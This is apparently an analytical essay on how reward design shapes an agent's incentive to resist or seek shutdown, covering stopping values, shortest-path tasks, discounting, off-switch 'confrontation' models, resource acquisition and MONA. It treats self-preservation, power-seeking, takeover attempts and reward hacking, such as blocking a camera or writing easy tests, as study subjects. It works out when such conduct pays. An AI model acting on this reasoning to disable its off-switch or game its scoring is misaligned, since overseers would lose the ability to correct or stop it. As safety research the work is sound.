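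The score for being stopped matters when a designer converts a reward with an upper limit into a cost that is never negative, *c* = *r*ₘₐₓ − *r*. This conversion preserves an agent's choices in a problem that runs forever, but an off-switch can change them. The agent in the earlier example receives 1 for each step in which it controls every server in a data center and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, permanent control is worth 100 and being off is worth 0. In the cost version, permanent control costs 0 and running without control costs 100. If the designer converts the off state as well, being off also costs 100, and the agent's preferences stay the same. If the designer leaves the off state at zero, being off costs 0, which is as good as permanently controlling every server.

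So Yann LeCun's remark about machines that minimize costs has some truth in it. If no cost can fall below zero and being off has zero cost, no plan can score better than immediate shutdown, and the agent has no reason to resist it. The same is true of a maximizer whose rewards never rise above zero. But this property can make an agent useless. A travel planner that incurs a cost for every minute of the journey, and none once it is off, would switch itself off before the journey began. Shortest-path tasks avoid this problem only if their designers don't count shutdown as reaching the goal.

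### Is this only a modelling slip?

An engineer might reply that all of this comes from scoring the stopped state badly, which careful designers avoid. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) gives an example of such care in an agent for adjusting hospital ventilators. The designers considered moving a reward from the end of an episode to every step of it, which would typically make an agent prefer longer episodes. They judged this safe for one of their rewards, which falls to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length, but not for the reward based on mortality, which doesn't fall in this way.

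But the error is easy to make, because common software makes it by default. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, notes that recent reinforcement learning libraries generally set the value after termination to zero, treating zero as uninformative. He points out that zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero.

Kobayashi tested the default on a simulated double pendulum that an agent has to keep upright, using two learning algorithms and two physics simulators. Average scores ranged from about 5,500 to 8,700 when an offset made every reward positive, and from about 35 to 141 when an offset made every reward negative. Falling over ends the episode, so agents that received only negative rewards had a reason to fall. Kobayashi's remedy, deliberately underestimating the value after termination, raised the scores with negative rewards to between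 about 6,000 and 9,100. This works well for a pendulum that shouldn't fall, but it also gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped.

Designers have even less control when a program learns the reward from human judgments. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behavior, and the program looks for rewards whose totals over each clip explain people's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. The data therefore can't determine the constant, even though the constant may determine whether the agent gets a higher total by ending the run. The paper discusses one solution, continuing every run forever in a stopped state with a reward of 0. This makes the runs equally long,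 but choosing 0 still sets the value of stopping. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) instead has an imitation-learning program learn the stopped state's reward from demonstrations.

An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) comes closest to the problem of shutdown. The researchers fine-tuned an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could halt it. In one test they attached no reward or penalty to being halted, so the agent should have kept its original policy. But the software recorded each halt as a termination, after which the agent could collect no more reward. The agent learned to avoid being halted, and its success rate at landing collapsed. The researchers' solution was to treat a halt as a pause in the data and credit the agent with the estimated value of the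 state it had reached. This is a single simulated task, but it shows a trained agent learning to avoid interventions because of how its designers recorded them.

Crediting the agent this way comes close to a neutral stopping value, which a fixed number usually can't provide. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent a press, or leave the button alone. The paper proves, under assumptions that include the agent caring only about outcomes and not about the tampering itself, that the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what follows no press, and press the button if it prefers what follows a press. It has no reason to interfere only if it is exactly indifferent. A stopping value of 100 makes the robot without extra machines indifferent. Once the robot has a second unit of output, staying on is worth 200 and it again has a reason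 to resist, so the stopping value has to rise with whatever the robot could still earn.

Crediting a robot at shutdown with everything it would have gone on to earn removes its incentive to resist shutdown but can strengthen its incentive to acquire resources. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance at every step that people press the off switch, and the robot can't influence them. If being off is worth 0, acquiring the first machine is worth less than simply working, because the robot will probably be off before the 20 steps are over. If the robot is credited with its lost earnings instead, the risk of shutdown no longer affects its score, and acquiring the machine is worth about 164, compared with 100 for simply working.

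## Shortest-path tasks

A robot that is credited at shutdown with its lost output still gains by acquiring machines, because its earnings never end. A shortest-path task ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent receives a penalty at every step until then and none afterward, so it has a reason to finish quickly but no reason to keep running afterward. It may still have a reason to acquire machines, if they shorten the job, and to avoid being switched off before the job is done.

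### The formal problem

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) gave the problem its current name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Eaton and Zadeh had earlier called it a problem of pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. If each state records both positions, interception means reaching one of a set of states, and the pursuer is looking for the shortest expected route to that set.

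A policy is "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one policy is proper and that every improper one has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The second assumption holds if every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, because an agent that might never reach the goal might then accumulate costs forever. Eaton and Zadeh required positive costs, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow negative ones, so an agent in their version may delay reaching the goal to collect a bonus, though it can't gain by delaying forever.

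Write *J*(*s*) for the lowest expected cost of getting from state *s* to the goal. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$J(s) = \min_{a}\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big], \qquad J(\text{goal}) = 0.$$

In words, the remaining cost is the cost of the next step plus the average remaining cost from the state it leads to, with the step chosen to minimize the sum. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that under their assumptions this equation has exactly one solution, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a minimizing action in every state. In one of their examples, an agent can move to the goal at a cost of 2 or stay where it is at a cost of 1. Staying has a lower immediate cost, but it leaves the agent with the same choice and the same remaining cost. The optimal policy is therefore to move to the goal immediately, and *J* is 2.

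The agent has an incentive to finish because each step adds cost, and small changes to the scoring can remove that incentive. If staying added no cost, the agent could loop forever. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) excludes such loops by assuming a minimum cost per step, since most actions take at least some time. The same problem arises in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025), which scores each run by its single highest-cost step. A loop adds nothing to that score if none of its steps exceeds the highest cost so far, so a time limit was necessary. Discounting can also remove the incentive to finish, as Hansen (2012) points out in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 per step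 forever adds up to only 10, so an agent would choose that over finishing at a cost of 12.

The definition has hardly changed since 1991. The 2026 robotics paper *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* uses it with the same two assumptions. Guin and Bhatnagar write that most reinforcement learning practitioners train on tasks that end at a goal or terminal state, and that several other criteria can be rewritten in this form.

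### How many machines a finite job justifies

Suppose the robot has a quota of *N* units and pays 1 per step until it fills it. A machine, which takes 20 steps to acquire and adds 1 unit per step, helps only with the units still to be made, so the robot should acquire all its machines before it starts work. With *m* extra machines, the job takes

$$T(m) = 20m + \frac{N}{m+1}$$

steps. For 60 units, one machine is best, and the job takes 50 steps instead of 60. For 600 units, four machines and five are equally good, and either cuts the job from 600 steps to 200. For 60,000 units the best number is 54, and the job takes about 2,171 steps.

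Acquiring the *m*-th machine takes 20 steps and saves *N*/*m* − *N*/(*m*+1) = *N*/(*m*(*m*+1)) steps, so the robot gains from it only if *N* is greater than 20*m*(*m*+1). The first machine is worth acquiring only for a job of more than 40 units, and the tenth only for a job of more than 2,200. The best number of machines is roughly √(*N*/20) − 1, so it is about ten times as large for a job 100 times as large.

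The square root comes from how this robot acquires its machines. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) analyzes an online game with a different rule. The player collects cookies and can spend them on items that produce more cookies. To reach a fixed number of cookies as fast as possible, the player should buy items as soon as each becomes affordable, then stop buying and wait. The robot's best plan has the same two phases. Unlike the robot, the player buys items with cookies, and every purchase speeds up cookie production, so later items take less time to buy.

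If each of the robot's machines cost 20 units of output instead of 20 steps, the best number would be about *N*/20, in direct proportion to the job. In the real game each purchase raises an item's price by 15 percent, and the best number then grows only a little faster than the number of digits in the target. Applying the formulas of Demaine and colleagues to the robot gives these numbers of machines:

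| Units to make | Each machine takes 20 steps | Each machine costs 20 units | First costs 20 units, each later one 15 percent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 600 | 4 or 5 | 28 or 29 | 8 |
| 60,000 | 54 | 2,998 or 2,999 | 33 |

All of these numbers are finite, unlike those for an agent whose output has value forever. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the job and on whether the agent can reinvest its output to grow faster. A robot that has to make 60,000 units and can reinvest its output has a reason to acquire about 3,000 machines, and its score doesn't include the value of what anyone else would have done with them.

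An overseer may learn more from when the robot acquires resources than from how much it acquires. Once the robot starts work, the number of units left only falls, so the robot never gains from going back for another machine. An overseer who sees a shortest-path agent acquiring resources late in a job has some evidence that the agent's plan has changed, or that its objective isn't the one in the formula.

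### Shutdown as a free exit

If people switch the robot off before it fills its quota, the penalty of 1 per step might stop because the robot is no longer running, or it might continue because the quota is still unfilled. Both readings are natural, and they give opposite results.

If the charge stops at shutdown, being shut down is as good for the robot as finishing. With 600 units to make, it expects a total charge of 200 if it works and none once it is off, so it would spend up to 200 steps getting someone to press the switch. Machines are useful to it only if they help it do this. Its incentive to get the switch pressed equals its remaining cost *J*, so it is largest at the start and shrinks as the work gets done.

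Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, call the version of AIXI that prefers death to negative rewards "fairly safe" but not very useful. They ask whether an agent that heads for shutdown in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches it in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average.

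The theorem excludes policies that "play dead" by going to a state that has almost the same rewards and transition probabilities as shutdown, but from which the agent can escape. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can add such a state and produce an agent that never shuts down. A designer who relies on shutdown having zero cost needs to define "off" as carefully as the cost function.

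Training may also fail to produce an agent that tries to reach the terminal state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose goal is to shut down. If it comes to value the steps that help it shut down for their own sake, it may stay on to keep taking them.

### Shutdown as a dead end with a price

Researchers in automated planning faced a version of this problem because a rover can get stuck or a robot can fall down a staircase, after which no action leads to the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero. Shutdown is a dead end for any agent that has to finish the job itself and can't be restarted.

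One of their proposals is to give the agent a fixed penalty *D* for ending up in a dead end. They give the example of someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get there in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger might miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice.

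Under this penalty, a state with a tiny chance of success can have a higher expected cost than failure itself, if the agent incurs costs while trying and will probably incur *D* as well. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at a cost of *D* whenever its expected remaining cost reaches *D*. They show that this is an ordinary shortest-path task with one extra action, which costs *D* and leads directly to the goal. The free exit is the special case in which *D* is zero.

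For an agent that has *J* left to pay, a press replaces a cost of *J* with a cost of *D*. The press makes it worse off by *D* − *J*. If there is a probability *q* that people are about to press the switch, the agent gains by spending *x* to prevent it whenever

$$x < q\,(D - J).$$

In the 600-unit job with *D* = 300 and a 10 percent chance of a press, *J* is 200 at the start, so the robot would spend up to 10 steps to prevent the press. After it has acquired five machines, *J* is 100 and the limit is 20 steps. With ten steps of work left, the limit is 29, so the robot would nearly quadruple its remaining time to remove a 10 percent risk. When it fills the quota, the limit drops to zero because a press can no longer make it worse off.

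This predicts that an agent has more reason to resist an imminent press of the switch as it nears the end of its task, because it has already done most of the work and would lose the whole benefit of finishing. The prediction is testable, and it contradicts the intuition that an agent with little left to do has little reason to resist. But a switch that people might press at any time threatens every remaining step, so an agent gains most by disabling it early. If the chance of a press is 1 in 1,000 at each step, disabling the switch for good is worth about 36 steps to the robot at the start, 24 when *J* is 100, and only 3 when ten steps remain. Anyone running shutdown tests on unfinished tasks would need to distinguish an imminent press from one that might come at any time.

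If *J* is greater than *D*, the incentive reverses, and the robot prefers shutdown. With *D* = 150, the robot is better off being shut down at the start than doing 200 steps of work, and it would spend up to 50 steps arranging the shutdown. Whether the robot can acquire machines can also determine which outcome it prefers. With *D* = 300, it prefers shutdown if there are no machines to acquire, because it faces 600 steps of work, but it resists shutdown if machines are available, because it then faces only 200.

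Setting the penalty equal to *J* at every moment would remove the incentive in both directions, much as crediting the robot with its lost earnings does when it maximizes a reward. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk at Google by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises an objection to this kind of compensation. The agent won't tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and it would be willing to approve an update that deleted the button's code.

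All of this assumes that the job stops when the agent does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes an exception for goals that an agent can delegate or reach by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs it. If the robot could set up a second robot to fill the quota, it would have little reason to resist being switched off, because the second robot would keep working. Gunter and colleagues suggest that a designer could count shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though they expect this to be hard to measure.

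### When finishing comes before everything else

Now suppose the charge of 1 per step continues after a press. The robot then never fills its quota, so its total cost is infinite. If the robot can rule out a press completely, only the policies that do so have a finite expected cost, and it will choose one of them however large that cost is. If it can't rule out a press, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the criterion ranks a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of a press the same as a reckless one.

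Kolobov and colleagues deal with this by comparing policies in two stages. They first prefer the policy with the higher probability of reaching the goal. If two policies have the same probability, they prefer the one with the lower expected cost, counting only the runs that succeed. Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest by climbers who place infinite value on their own lives.

A robot scored this way would take 10,000 steps to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a press. It would do this whether it was starting the job or ten steps from the end, so its resistance doesn't peak at any point in the job. It would also take any resource that made success even slightly more likely. Cost matters only for choosing among plans that are exactly equally likely to succeed.

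*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of failed runs, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. The agent can then take a special action to give up, after which it incurs no further cost. The agent still puts its probability of reaching the goal ahead of cost, so the variant doesn't change how hard it tries while success is possible. Once success is impossible, however, the agent has no reason to keep running.

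A designer could create the incentives of an infinite penalty without deliberately choosing one. Kolobov and colleagues proved that every task with finitely many states and actions has a finite threshold above which any penalty produces the same optimal policies as the two-stage rule. There might be no such threshold if an agent could always reduce the risk slightly further by taking more steps. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and can take 50 extra steps to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a press. It will do so if *D* is above 50,010. If that is its only way to affect the risk, any higher penalty has the same effect as an infinite one.

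In practice the threshold can be much lower. Kolobov and colleagues tried a penalty of 500 on 21 standard planning problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. On every problem, the resulting policy was also optimal under the two-stage rule. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty. A designer who picks a large round number to discourage failure could give finishing absolute priority without realizing it.

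If the penalty *D* is too low, an agent may have no reason to prefer certain success to a risky alternative. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can reach the goal for certain at a cost of 3, or accept a 50% chance of hitting a dead end at a cost of 1. At *D* = 4, both choices have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between them. A designer who wants a reliable robot therefore has a reason to raise *D*, but doing so also makes the robot resist shutdown more strongly.

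Zhang and colleagues provide a method for ranking several costs strictly, so that no improvement in a lower-ranked cost can make up for any increase in a higher-ranked one. A designer could try to put safety above finishing by ranking interference with the off-switch highest, but in their formulation the ranking applies only to policies that complete the mission with probability 1. If people might press the switch and a press ends the mission, a policy that leaves the switch alone doesn't qualify, so the ranking can't favor it. The designer would have to define the mission as "finish or be shut down", which makes shutdown an exit again and requires choosing a cost for it.

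A deadline limits the stakes differently. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) compares minimizing average travel time with maximizing the chance of arriving by a deadline. In its example, driving to work has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but can take 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes 99 percent of the time.

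If the robot is scored only on whether it makes 600 units within 250 steps, the most it can lose from a press is one job, and it has no reason to resist once the deadline has passed. But the fastest plan takes 200 steps, and using the other 50 doesn't lower the robot's score, so it would use all 50 to remove even a tiny risk of a press. With no such risk, it would be indifferent between acquiring two machines and nine, since either is enough to meet the deadline.

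### When the agent can't tell that it has finished

The incentive to resist vanishes at the goal only if the agent knows that it has arrived. Hansen describes an extension by Patek to tasks in which the agent can't observe its state directly and has to keep track of probabilities instead. Patek explicitly assumes that reaching the goal produces a unique signal, so the agent always recognizes the end.

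Without that signal, a robot with a penalty-free goal state should behave exactly as if it knew that work remained, even when it is 99.9 percent sure that it has filled its quota. If it has filled the quota, its actions no longer incur any penalty, so that case doesn't affect the comparison between plans. If ten steps remained in the other case, the robot would still take up to 29 steps to prevent a 10 percent chance of a press, and becoming more confident that it had finished wouldn't change this.

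MIRI's talk uses the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia* to make the same point as Bostrom's example of recounting paperclips. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so it will use any spare resources to make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. MIRI concludes that a goal that looks limited can become open-ended once the agent maximizes an expected score. This is true of the broom because using more time or water doesn't lower its score.

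The result would change if the penalty for each step continued until the agent itself declared the job finished. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it makes that declaration, and loses *D* points if the declaration is wrong. At 99.9 percent confidence and *D* = 300, the expected penalty for a wrong declaration is 0.3 points, which is less than the penalty for one more step, so the robot stops. At *D* = 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 points. If each check takes one step and makes an error ten times less likely, the first check reduces the expected penalty by 9 points and a second would reduce it by only 0.9, so the robot checks once and stops. It would keep checking forever only if a correct finish had absolute priority, or if checking added no penalty. Checking might add no penalty if only time is penalized and the robot can take over more sensors without slowing down.

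*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post, considers asking the machine only to achieve its goal with some probability *p* below 1. It objects that the machine would never be fully certain of having reached *p*, which leads to an infinite regress. The objection seems weaker for the agents in Hansen's account, because the program computes the probability as a number and can compare it with *p*. Such an agent can stop, but it needs an accurate model of the world to stop at the right time. An agent still below *p* has the same reasons as before to keep running and to acquire whatever would help it reach *p*.

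## Discounted returns

A shortest-path agent eventually has no use for more machines because its job ends, but an agent that maximizes a discounted return always has more reward ahead of it. The discount factor γ limits how much the agent will give up now to get that later reward. A reward loses half its weight after a delay of about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

### How many machines the robot acquires

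Suppose the robot works indefinitely and nobody is going to press its off-switch. Without extra machines, its work is worth 1/(1−γ). If it starts by acquiring a machine, it earns nothing for 20 steps and 2 per step after that, which is worth 2γ²⁰/(1−γ). The machine therefore pays only if

$$2\gamma^{20} > 1,$$

which means that γ has to be above about 0.966. At that value, a delay of 20 steps halves the weight of a reward, which exactly cancels the doubling of output.

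The *m*-th machine raises output from *m* to *m*+1 units per step and delays all of it by 20 steps. The robot gains from it if (*m*+1)γ²⁰ is greater than *m*, so it stops acquiring machines at the first *m* for which

$$\frac{m}{m+1} \ge \gamma^{20}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the right side is about 0.818. The fourth machine is worth acquiring because 4/5 is less than 0.818, but the fifth isn't because 5/6 is more, so the robot acquires 4 machines. It acquires 49 at γ = 0.999 and 499 at γ = 0.9999.

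The best number of machines grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which people often call the agent's horizon. In the quota job, it grew only with the square root of the job's size. At γ = 0.999, the robot produces nothing for its first 980 steps and still gets about 19 times the discounted return it would get by never acquiring a machine.

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. If designers make the robot act twice as often and leave γ at 0.99, acquiring a machine takes 40 steps instead of 20, and the robot acquires two machines instead of four. To keep its behavior the same, they would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

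The numbers are finite because every machine takes 20 steps, however many the robot already has. If the robot instead gives up 20 units of output for each machine, then at γ = 0.99 its output can grow faster than the weight of future rewards shrinks. It can always score better by waiting longer to stop adding machines and start delivering, so it has no optimal policy. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because the robot's rewards have no upper bound. A shortage of materials would presumably stop the growth at some point.

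Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes the conjecture and notes that they don't argue for it at length. The robot fits the conjecture, since its reward doesn't account for whoever had the machines before. But it acquires machines only because they raise its output, and it would acquire none at any γ if they didn't.

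### Paying to stay on

Discounting also affects how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that receives a reward *r* per step until people shut it down, which happens with probability *p* at each step. At any time the agent can "confront" them, which covers anything from disabling its off-switch to using force. Confronting has a one-time cost *C* and takes one step, during which the agent doesn't receive *r*. After that, it runs forever.

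If the agent never confronts anyone, a reward *t* steps away arrives only if the agent has survived *t* chances of shutdown, so its expected return is *r*/(1−γ(1−*p*)). If it confronts them immediately, its return is γ*r*/(1−γ) − *C*. The incentive to confront is the difference,

$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

At γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, the first term is 99*r* and the last is 50.25*r*, so removing the threat pays if *C* is below 48.75*r*. The same formula gives these limits for other values, in multiples of *r*:

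| | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | never pays | never pays | 3.7 |
| γ = 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.75 | 89.8 |
| γ = 0.999 | 498.75 | 908 | 989 |

"Never pays" means the agent wouldn't confront anyone even at *C* = 0, because it would lose more by skipping one step of work than it would gain in safety. At *C* = 0, Saklakov's threshold simplifies to γ > 1/(1+√*p*), which is about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk.

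The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which matters a lot at γ = 0.99. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, and not confronting carried a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, then even at *C* = 0 the agent would need a chance of success above 51 percent to attempt it. At γ = 0.999, it would need only about 9 percent. A patient agent may therefore attempt a takeover that will probably fail, because it expects to be shut down eventually if it does nothing.

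It also assumes that *p* stays fixed whatever the agent does. Saklakov relaxes this assumption informally in a game between the agent and its overseers, and concludes that peace isn't stable unless Δ is negative, because people who expect a confrontation will try to shut the agent down first. The table suggests that merely threatening more frequent shutdowns could backfire, since at γ = 0.99, raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward the agent will give up from 48.75*r* to 89.8*r*.

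Saklakov also proves that an "aligned" agent never confronts anyone, but this follows from representing alignment as a penalty *C* larger than any possible gain. Whether a fixed penalty deters the agent depends on γ. With *p* = 0.01, a penalty of 100*r* deters it at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.999, where it would accept a penalty of up to 908*r*.

### Acquiring machines first

In Saklakov's model, the agent does best by confronting people immediately or never, since waiting only exposes it to more risk. Saklakov notes that this could change if the agent became more capable over time. The robot can become more capable by acquiring machines.

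Suppose the robot has γ = 0.99 and faces a 1 percent chance of a press at every step. The risk makes distant rewards less likely to arrive, much as a lower γ would, so the robot acquires two machines instead of four. If it first removes the threat, it has a reason to acquire all four. Removing the threat immediately rather than never gains the robot about 154 in total, about three times what it would gain if there were no machines to acquire.

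At *C* = 170, removing the threat immediately is worse than leaving it in place. But once the robot has two machines, it has more output to protect, and removing the threat becomes the better choice. Acquiring the machines first and then removing the threat is better than either of Saklakov's options. An overseer who saw the robot leave its off-switch alone for the first 40 steps couldn't conclude that it would continue to do so.

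### Patience doesn't set the direction

All of these figures assume that the agent receives zero after shutdown and a positive *r* before it. If *r* is −1, the formula gives Δ = −*C* − 48.75 at γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, so removing the threat isn't worthwhile even when *C* is zero. The agent would instead give up as much as 50.25 in reward to get someone to shut it down immediately. A higher γ strengthens this incentive, raising the amount to 91 at γ = 0.999.

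The one exception comes from how the model treats the step spent on confrontation. At γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.01, an agent with *r* = −1 gains slightly by confronting people if *C* is below about 0.17, because it skips that step's penalty. If it still received −1 during that step, under the formula it would not gain from confrontation at any γ.

With a reward of *d* instead of zero for every step spent switched off, confrontation at γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01 pays when

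$$C + r < 49.75\,(r - d).$$

The left side is the agent's total loss from confrontation, including the reward lost during that step. The factor 49.75 depends only on γ and *p*, and it grows as γ approaches 1. The sign of *r* − *d* still determines the direction of the incentive. Saklakov's broader claim, that a misaligned agent will avoid shutdown for almost any reward function, relies on the theorems of Turner and colleagues, since the formula alone doesn't support it.

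### Thornley's theorem on patience

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a more general theorem about patience that doesn't assume a discount factor. It covers cases where an agent must give something up to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley's other theorem, about preventing or causing a press, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses, assumes the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

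Suppose an agent achieves *i* at an early step and *j* at a later one. Call it patient about this case if it would give up an amount *e* early to gain *ke* later, and would turn down an extra *e* early if that meant losing *le* later. Thornley shows that at least one of these statements is then true:

- The agent would give up *e* early if it could then continue with *j* + *ke* at the later step instead of being shut down.
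- The agent would forgo an extra *e* early if it could then be shut down at the later step instead of continuing with *j* − *le*.

The more patient the agent is, the smaller *k* and *l* can be, so the agent will make a larger sacrifice for a given later gain or loss. The conclusion is "prevent or cause" because the theorem doesn't specify how the agent values being shut down.

The theorem has four further premises. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has. Given any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. It is indifferent between two runs with the same achievements at every step and the same shutdown time.

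An agent that maximizes a discounted return with a fixed stopping value meets all four premises. For such an agent, *k* and *l* must exceed 1/γⁿ when the two steps are *n* steps apart. With ten steps between them, this threshold is about 1.11 at γ = 0.99 and 2.87 at γ = 0.9. The theorem does not apply to an agent credited at shutdown with whatever it would have earned, because the value of shutdown then depends on what else the agent could have done, which violates the first premise.

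Thornley considers an agent that discovers facts and argues that, to be even slightly useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it is shut down now or after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A discounted agent will do this if γ is above 0.495, far below the 0.966 the robot needs before it will acquire a machine. The example depends on the assumption about shutdown, which amounts to giving the stopped state the same score as a step without discoveries.

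The theorem doesn't show that agents will often have such opportunities, or that interfering with a button will sacrifice little enough reward to be worthwhile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a different objection to Thornley's argument. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about harm or about people's wishes may prefer shutdown once someone asks for it. This is a good reply for agents with such goals, but not for the robot, whose reward counts only units of work, because the request isn't evidence of how many units it can produce.

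### Short horizons as a safety measure

Thornley suggests training impatient agents with discounted rewards and calls the approach promising, but warns that every degree of impatience makes an agent either less useful or less safe. For example, at γ = 0.9, the robot won't spend 20 steps acquiring a machine or give up a single step to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown. But it also won't make any investment that takes 20 steps to double its output, including ones its owners would like.

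Now suppose the robot can steal a machine in one step. The test for the *m*-th machine becomes *m*/(*m*+1) < γ. At γ = 0.9 the robot steals eight machines and is indifferent to a ninth. If buying a machine takes 20 steps, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 removes the incentive to buy but not to steal.

Delayed penalties also deter an impatient agent less. Suppose there is only one machine, the robot can get it only by stealing it, and it is fined 200 50 steps after the theft. At γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 98 to the robot and the discounted fine is 121, so it doesn't steal. At γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 8 and the discounted fine is about 1, so it steals. Courts and regulators are slow, so a designer who relies on them might prefer a patient agent.

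Discounting never reduces a future reward to zero. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.0027 percent of its weight, so 100,000 units at that distance are still worth more than 2 units now. A hard limit on the horizon would completely remove the incentive to pursue rewards beyond it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method with such a limit. In its basic form, the agent maximizes only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to γ = 0. An overseer adds a score to that reward based on how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. For example, an overseer could give the robot 2 points for each step it spends acquiring an approved machine and 1 point for each step it spends working. The robot would acquire that machine and have no reason to start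 on another.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent scored this way has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, while an ordinarily trained agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

One test used a small simulated world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Blocking the camera increases reward only later. Agents with a one-step horizon didn't learn to do it, and it became more likely as the horizon grew. In a second test, a language model wrote its own test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. The short-horizon version received less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

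*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the box-pushing task from the original project's released data. The agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with an ideal overseer. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that seldom accomplishes anything also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

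Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. Their coding model could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Designers decide what counts as one step, and if a step can contain an entire program, a one-step horizon may leave room for a good deal of planning. Cheating also returned in a loan-approval task when the overseer based its approval on the results of letting another model finish the job.

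MONA's drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

A designer could also make an agent care about the future but not about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to collect as many coins as they can in whatever time they have, and to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Unlike an impatient robot, an agent trained this way could still acquire machines when a long run made them worthwhile. The paper objects that such agents pass up longer runs even when these would produce far more,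 and calls the lost performance a "safety tax". This loss has no upper limit, since a designer can always imagine a longer run with more coins.

Developers have a strong reason to want longer horizons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helps models solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions.

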